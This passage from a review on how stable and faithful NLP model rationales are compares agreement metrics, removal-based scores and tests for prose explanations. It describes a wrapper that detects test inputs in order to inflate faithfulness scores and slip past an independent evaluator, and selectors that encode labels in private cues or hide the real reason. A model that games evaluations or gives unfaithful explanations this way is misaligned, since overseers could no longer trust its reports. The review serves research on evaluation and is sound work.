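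The larger models received the same edits, so comparing positions should have raised their flip rates too, unless their top word was often at the start of the text. High confidence could have caused this. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9999 and removing any single word barely changes it, software that rounds probabilities to three decimals will score every word zero. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the leftmost word, so the first word would win before and after the edit. The flip rate would be 0, and the explanation would contain no information. They consider whether high confidence explains the stability, but their check only removes texts whose label changed. Reporting how often words tied would be a better test.

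RoBERTa's label never changed on any of the three datasets, even when a fifth of the words were missing. A classifier that gave every text the same label would do this too, and its word scores might be mostly noise. The paper reports no accuracy figures that could rule this out for RoBERTa.

Even if the measurements are sound, they don't show that the newer design causes the stability. The smallest of the larger models has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate design from size. Size probably matters, since Llama's flip rate fell from 0.150 to 0.083 between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions. They also tried LIME, but only on BERT, so their results don't show whether the larger models' advantage holds with other explainers. On BERT, the top word changed more often with LIME than with one-word removal (74.4% against 58.9% on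 the same 180 cases).

### When the model marks its own evidence

A language model that marks evidence usually has to write the words out again and may miscopy them. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, asked models to copy the shortest passages that support a claim, using 186 pairs of claims and texts in Czech or Slovak. The worst model, Mixtral, gave invalid answers for 61.8% of the pairs. *SEER* (2025) tested copying alone and found that Llama 3.2 1B reproduced a text exactly 73% of the time, while a smaller Qwen model always did. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports early signs that detailed step-by-step instructions lead models to paraphrase passages instead of extracting them.

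Before-and-after comparisons are harder when a model misquotes the text. If it marks "huge tan head" before an edit and writes "large tan head" after it, the second answer has no exact match in the text and so no mask. A researcher could drop the text, count a complete shift or look for the nearest match. Dropping it is risky because models probably fail most often on difficult texts, where their evidence may also be least stable. Jarolím and colleagues warn that leaving out invalid answers may inflate their own scores in this way.

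On the valid answers, the two best models had F1 scores of 55 and 56 (out of 100) against one set of annotations, compared with 48 between the two sets of human annotations. The models' scores cover fewer texts, so this doesn't show that the models agree with people more than people agree with each other. The F1 is also unusual because it pairs each marked span with at most one span in the other set and averages the F1 of the pairs, so that marking more evidence doesn't lower the score. If a model first marks "huge tan head", then adds "thick lacing", and the annotator marked only the first phrase, the score apparently stays at 1, so this F1 would miss that the rationale had grown.

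Brandl and Eberle compared the highlights of four open models with human highlights. They used Cohen's kappa instead of F1 because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on film-review sentences, between 0.12 and 0.48 on news articles about forced labour, and between 0.12 and 0.24 on climate claims. They ran every model with three random seeds and reported how much kappa varied. But kappa, like F1, can stay the same when the highlighted words change. Comparing the highlights from the three runs would measure the stability of the highlights directly.

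The prompt can also change how closely a model's evidence matches human annotations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to change a text just enough to reverse their own prediction. They measured the share of changes that fell inside ERASER's human annotations. If a model changed "huge" to "tiny" and "dark-brown" to "pale" in the beer review, its score would be 0.50, because only "huge" is in the gold rationale.

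When the prompt told the models to identify the key evidence first, more of their changes fell inside the human annotations, but fewer of the altered texts reversed the prediction. Changing the prompt therefore raised the score for agreement with people, even though the model and the original text stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that evaluations rarely measure sensitivity to the prompt separately.

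In some of this work, "flip rate" means the share of altered texts that change the model's label, not how often the top word changes. Kalyvas and colleagues want this rate to be high. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, measure it after inserting loaded phrases into reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, where a high rate is bad.

None of these studies measured both agreement with human annotations and stability under edited text. Jarolím and colleagues and Brandl and Eberle measured only agreement, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured only stability. Kalyvas and colleagues came closest, since they scored the same models and texts under three prompts, but they didn't report how much the evidence overlapped between prompts.

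### Comparing explanations in prose

The team behind the one-word removal study also tested written explanations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, gave four models a shopper's history and asked why a shop was recommending a particular product. They then altered the history, for example by adding random items or shuffling the order, and compared the new explanation with the old one using four measures:

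- **Semantic similarity** is the cosine similarity of the word counts. Despite its name, it compares words and not meanings.
- **Keyword stability** is the Jaccard index of the nouns, product names, categories and descriptive adjectives.
- **Structural consistency** is BLEU, a score from machine translation that usually counts shared runs of one to four words.
- **Length stability** is 1 minus the difference in length divided by the longer length.

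All four can go badly wrong. Suppose a model first explains its rating of a beer with "The beer looks good because the head is thick", and later gives one of these explanations instead:

| Later explanation | Word-count cosine | Keywords | BLEU | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dense foam gives this pint an attractive appearance" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| "The beer looks good because the head is not thick" | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

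The first gives the same reason in different words, and the second gives the opposite reason in nearly the same words. With equal weights, the first would score 0.22 and the second 0.91.

In the experiment, the four measures averaged 0.60, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.71. Zhang and colleagues combined them into an overall score, which ranged from 0.492 for the two smallest models to 0.532 for Llama 70B. They gave semantic similarity the highest weight but didn't publish the weights, and no weights could produce both scores from their published averages. Every measure rises by at least 0.047 from Qwen 7B to Llama 70B, so any weighted average must rise by at least that much, but the overall score rises by only 0.040.

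It is also unclear how much the altered histories contributed to the differences between explanations. The average overall score was 0.533 for the mildest changes and 0.524 for the most severe. The scores would be similar if the models reworded their explanations almost as much when nothing had changed, and the paper reports no control with unaltered histories. The data also cover only 20 invented shoppers, each with 25 altered histories per model.

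Some of the changes were probably right. In one example, the researchers added sports items to the history of a shopper who had mostly bought beauty products. The new explanation mentioned an active lifestyle, which fairly described the altered history. An explanation that ignored the sports items would have scored higher.

### Comparing meanings

Sentence embeddings, which represent sentences as vectors, handle the first row of the table better, because sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors even if they share no words. They are much less reliable on the second row. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) notes that "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" are likely to get a high similarity score. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the same weakness with descriptions of a horse that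 is white and a horse that is not.

A change in embedding can also reflect a change of style. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) altered programming tasks step by step, first hiding the function's name and then adding jargon, and tracked the explanations that models wrote with their code. Hiding the name alone moved the explanations a median cosine distance of about 0.24 from the originals. More than half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more still came with code that passed the original tests. The paper dismisses such drift as noise. That may be premature, because two different algorithms can pass the same tests, and the explanation might have changed along with the algorithm.

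*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It splits each explanation into separate claims and asks a second model how likely one claim is to follow from another. It does this in both directions:

distance = 1 − (probability that B follows from A + probability that A follows from B) / 2

If the "dense foam" sentence and the original implied each other with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 (invented figures), their distance would be 0.15. For the "not thick" sentence, both probabilities should be close to 0, so the distance would be close to 1. If one claim only adds a detail to the other, the longer claim implies the shorter one but not vice versa, so the distance would be around 0.5.

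The method then matches the claims in order, adds 1 for each claim left over and divides by the number of claims in the longer explanation. Matching in order makes sense for a mathematical argument, where each step depends on the previous one, but not for a list of reasons. If a model says that the head is thick and the colour is dark, then gives the same two reasons in reverse order, the distance is about 1, as high as for two unrelated explanations.

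Another approach is to question the model about its explanation. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give the example of a model that explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, but says that penguins can't. Training on consistent examples improved consistency by a relative 10.0% on the datasets used for training and by 4.5% on seven others. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) uses one model to ask follow-up questions about another's explanation. Such questions can reveal a contradiction but may miss a rationale shift, because a model that first gives the head as its reason and later the colour hasn't contradicted itself.

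A few experiments avoid free prose. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) used models' numerical ratings of how aversive their situation was. These ratings are easy to compare but don't include reasons. After a call to a tool named "reset_state", the average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1, although only the framing had changed, not the models' functional state.

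Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked models to name the three factors that most influenced a decision, either in their own words or from a fixed list, then asked again with the same input. When models chose a financial adviser, 92.9% of the positions in the top three changed with free wording and 23.5% with the list. When they rated the risk of a prompt, the figures were 85.8% and 24.0%. Most of the apparent instability therefore came from paraphrase. The rate of about 24% with the list overstates how often the factors themselves changed, because swapping first and second place counts as two changes out of three. But the input was the same both times, so a real shift in explanations would have to exceed this level of noise.

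## Does a stable rationale show what the model relied on?

Neither gold F1 nor a direct comparison of two rationales measures how the highlighted words affect the prediction. An explainer could highlight the same irrelevant words before and after an edit, or it could switch to new words while the model kept using the old ones.

### When the predictor sees only the rationale

In an extractive model, a rationale shift always changes the words that the predictor receives, but not always the information they carry. For example, in the colour code that Yu and colleagues suspected, switching between two colour words that both stand for "positive" would be a rationale shift but would give the predictor no new information.

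*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes how a selector and predictor can create such a cue even in a dataset that contains none. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector happens to pick them more often from positive ones. The predictor receives only the selected words, so it learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. That rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens the link. In one positive beer review, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, a trained model selected only "." and still predicted the right label.

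The researchers also trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no incentive to choose useful words. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so the selections contained little real evidence about the beer's aroma. Memorising individual reviews could explain part of the 95%, because the predictor did not generalise well to new reviews.

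Another experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained an attacker to pick words from each review that would make the predictor give the opposite label. The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary predictor, but only about half the time after they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. Some of its successes may have come from genuine evidence, since many reviews contain both praise and criticism.

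Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether the positions of the selected words could encode a model's prediction. They trained a separate classifier to guess the prediction from the mask alone, without any words. For Lei and colleagues' design on IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the predictor itself used the mask this way.

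They also describe how a selector could hide the real reason. In their invented example, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", the selector associates "Iran" with negative reviews but passes on "disappointed", a reason people would accept. If an edit replaced "Iran" with another cue for a negative review, the rationale would still be "disappointed". Gold F1 and a direct comparison would both show no change, although the real reason had changed.

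A selector's choices can also stabilize before it has found good evidence. In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, Liu, Deng and colleagues measured how much a selector's choices changed from one training step to the next, as 1 minus the F1 between the two rationales. After about 100 passes through the beer data, the difference was only about 4%. By then the overlap with human marks had stopped improving, and accuracy was still rising on the training reviews but not on new ones.

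### Removing words to test reliance

With a post-hoc explainer, the classifier reads the whole text, so a change in the highlighted words may come from the explainer alone. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that test the words on the classifier itself:

comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(rationale alone)

P is the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without the words. Low sufficiency means that the words alone are nearly enough for full confidence. (Some papers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better.)

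Suppose a classifier reads the beer review before and after someone inserts "yet coincidentally first as given". With invented probabilities of "positive", the scores could be:

| Review | Words tested | Full text | Words alone | Words removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | huge tan head | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Edited | huge tan head | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
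| Edited | thick lacing | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Edited | both phrases | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Edited | the five inserted words | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.02 |

If the explainer switches from "huge tan head" to "thick lacing", it has replaced one piece of evidence with an equally good one, because the two phrases score about the same in the edited review. "Huge tan head" also scores about as well as it did before the edit, so there is no evidence that the model now relies on something different. If the explainer switches to the inserted words instead, the new rationale fails both tests.

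Gold F1 would fall in both cases, but it can't show whether the model responds to the new words. If the inserted words alone had produced a probability of 0.95, the rationale would be just as meaningless to a reader, but the problem would be in the model, not the explainer.

Neither phrase has high comprehensiveness on its own, because removing one leaves the other in place. Carton, Rathore and Tan give a real example in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. A Wikipedia comment contained two insults, and annotators marked only one. The model was just as confident with the marked insult alone as with the full comment, but removing that insult lowered its confidence by only 0.001. Testing the old and new rationales together, as in the fourth row of the table, shows whether they are substitutes of this kind.

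Comprehensiveness is also a poor test of whether the model relied on inserted text. Removing a whole insertion restores the original text, so the insertion's comprehensiveness is the model's confidence after the edit minus its confidence before. If an attack leaves confidence unchanged, the score is 0 even if the model would respond strongly to the inserted words alone.

Extractive models need a different test because their predictor never receives the full text. A researcher can compare the predictor's confidence when given the old and new rationales, but a model whose extractor and predictor share a private code would pass this test. Giving the same rationales to a separate classifier trained on full texts, as in the beer experiment with random selections, is more likely to expose such a code.

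For explainers that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These are their results on film reviews:

| Explainer | Agreement with human marks (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The three explainers rank in opposite orders on agreement with people and influence on the model, and the same happened on MultiRC and CoS-E. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME came first on both measures. The two measures don't always conflict, but neither can replace the other.

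### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues applied both tests to human rationales from six datasets, with four kinds of classifier. For RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, the rationales' comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler classifiers. The same rationale can therefore score worse just because the classifier is more accurate.

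Part of the problem is that a model can be confident without any evidence. Annotators who were asked to mark personal attacks marked nothing in the Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one ." This empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 on the scale that Carton and colleagues use, where 1 is best, because the model also predicts "no attack" for an empty text.

Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, which is how much confidence the model gains from having any text at all. With DeYoung and colleagues' definitions, the corrected scores simplify to:

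null difference = P(full text) − P(empty text)

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Both are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If the beer classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.50, the null difference for the edited review is 0.38. The normalised sufficiency is then 0.84 for "thick lacing" and 0.05 for the inserted words, barely better than the empty text.

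On FEVER, human rationales seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation removed most of the gap. A similar gap between labels remained on film reviews and MultiRC. Normalisation becomes unreliable when the null difference is small. When it is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the model's confidence can move either score by half its range.

Carton and colleagues also deleted random parts of each human rationale and measured how fast the scores fell. For film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly, which suggests that the rationales contained several reasons, any one of which was enough. For MultiRC, where annotators marked two to four sentences that the answer depends on, sufficiency fell quickly. Losing half of a rationale is therefore probably a more serious change on MultiRC than on film reviews, even if the overlap between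 the old and new rationales is the same.

### Can these scores be trusted?

One objection is that removing words creates texts unlike any the model has learned from, so a fall in confidence might reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of evidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the fall is real model behaviour. But they argue that people expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data, and a model's response to text with words removed depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights.

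They propose training the model from the start on each text and a damaged copy of it, which has the same label but keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

Training on damaged texts also changed the scores a great deal. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the most comprehensive one for each text. These sets averaged a comprehensiveness of 55.8 (out of 100) for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on damaged texts. Much of the original score apparently came from the models' unfamiliarity with damaged texts. This remedy doesn't help explain a model already in use, because retraining it produces a different model. For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend hiding words from the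 model's attention or replacing them with a mask token, which disturbed predictions less than the alternatives they tested.

In their toolkit, Dhaini and colleagues use softer versions of both tests that partly obscure words instead of deleting them. On film reviews, SHAP agreed best with human marks but ranked seventh of eight explainers on soft sufficiency. They write that DeepLift, which traces changes in a network's activations back to the input words, did particularly well on the soft measures. But it ranks sixth and seventh in their printed scores, and a simple gradient method ranks first on both measures.

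A developer can also inflate the scores deliberately. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper around a classifier that works in three steps:

1. A detector judges whether the input is a normal text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale removed.
2. For a normal text, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual prediction.
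3. For a rationale alone it reports full confidence in the original label, and for a text without its rationale it reports none.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy. It raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. With such a wrapper, a before-and-after test could give the same high scores whether the rationale moved to meaningless words or to good evidence.

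An independent evaluator only partly solves the problem. EVAL-X, a method designed to catch private codes, gives the selected words to a separate model trained on texts with random words missing. Hsia and colleagues got around it by selecting the words most typical of whichever label the classifier had predicted. With ten such words per film review, the evaluator was 83.7% accurate, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test. These words look like reasonable evidence, but this way of selecting them doesn't check what the classifier used.

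Hsia and colleagues conclude that these scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, though they don't rule out better ones. Their objection is strongest when a developer wants a high score. It matters less when a researcher compares two rationales from a model that nobody has tuned for the test, but an explainer can still score well through the same weakness even if nobody intends to cheat. Hase and colleagues found that trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Such a search could return different words on each run with nearly equal scores, so it would also need a control on unedited texts.

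### The same question for explanations in prose

A prose explanation isn't part of the input, so researchers can't delete it and check whether the label changes. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, propose a test called robustness equivalence. They trained T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to produce a label and an explanation together, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the numerical representations of the input words. If the label and the explanation are connected, both should remain stable under mild noise and degrade at about the same noise level. An explanation that stayed the same after the label had changed would suggest a weak connection, even though it would score well on most measures of stability.

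They judged the explanations by how much these improved another model's accuracy on the task. On CoS-E, label accuracy fell most between noise levels 15 and 20, and the explanations were least useful at 20. One question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. At noise level 10, the model answered "have fun" and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

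Wiegreffe and colleagues present this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an explanation to be faithful. The test is fairly easy to pass, because two unrelated models would also fail together once the input became unreadable. In a second, more specific test, hiding the words that most influenced the label damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that most influenced the explanation damaged the labels. The label and explanation therefore depended on some of the same words, though the model could still have used them in different ways.

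Their results also show why sufficiency is a poor test of prose explanations, which people write to add to a question rather than replace it. On one version of CoS-E, a model given only the human explanation chose the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% when it also received the question.

### Should agreement with people count?

If a rule always highlights the first two words of a review, removing those words would usually show that an ordinary classifier depends little on them. But if an extractive model's predictor receives only those two words, the rationale is both stable and faithful in the narrow sense, even if it is useless to a reader. That doesn't necessarily mean a good explanation must also match what people would mark.

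Jacovi and Goldberg argue in their earlier paper that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People can't judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the system, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with how it made its predictions.

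In the later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A user wants to understand a decision, but an explainer rewarded for being convincing may instead persuade the user that a wrong decision was right. They instead propose predicting from the full text first, then selecting words, then verifying that the same predictor gives the same label from those words alone. Because the prediction comes first, the selector can't influence it. But many different sets of words could pass the check, so a change from one verified rationale to another would be weak evidence that the model relied on something different.

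*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and Liu and colleagues nevertheless rely mainly on overlap with human marks. Human marks can show whether a rationale is good, but accuracy can't, because a model that selects full stops can still predict accurately. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, training a basic model to ignore spurious cues raised its accuracy on beer appearance by only 3.1 points but raised its gold F1 from 48.8 to 57.8, with about 10% of the words selected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may not be a perfect metric, but write that earlier work has found it meaningful in practice.

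The two sides are partly answering different questions. Liu and colleagues want to find the words that connect a text with its true label, whichever model makes the prediction, and human marks are reasonable evidence of which words those are. Jacovi and Goldberg want to know why a particular model made a particular prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a middle position. It describes people's habit of attributing intentions to a model as having both benefits and risks, since it can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

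Jacovi and Goldberg have the stronger case when the goal is to detect changes in a model's reasons, although low agreement with people is still a useful warning of a private code. The difference is clearest when a prediction is wrong. If a model calls the beer's appearance poor and gives "huge tan head" as its rationale, gold F1 is the same as for a correct prediction, because a person would have marked those words too. The rationale reveals the error if the model relied on those words and misread them, but hides it if the model relied on something else.
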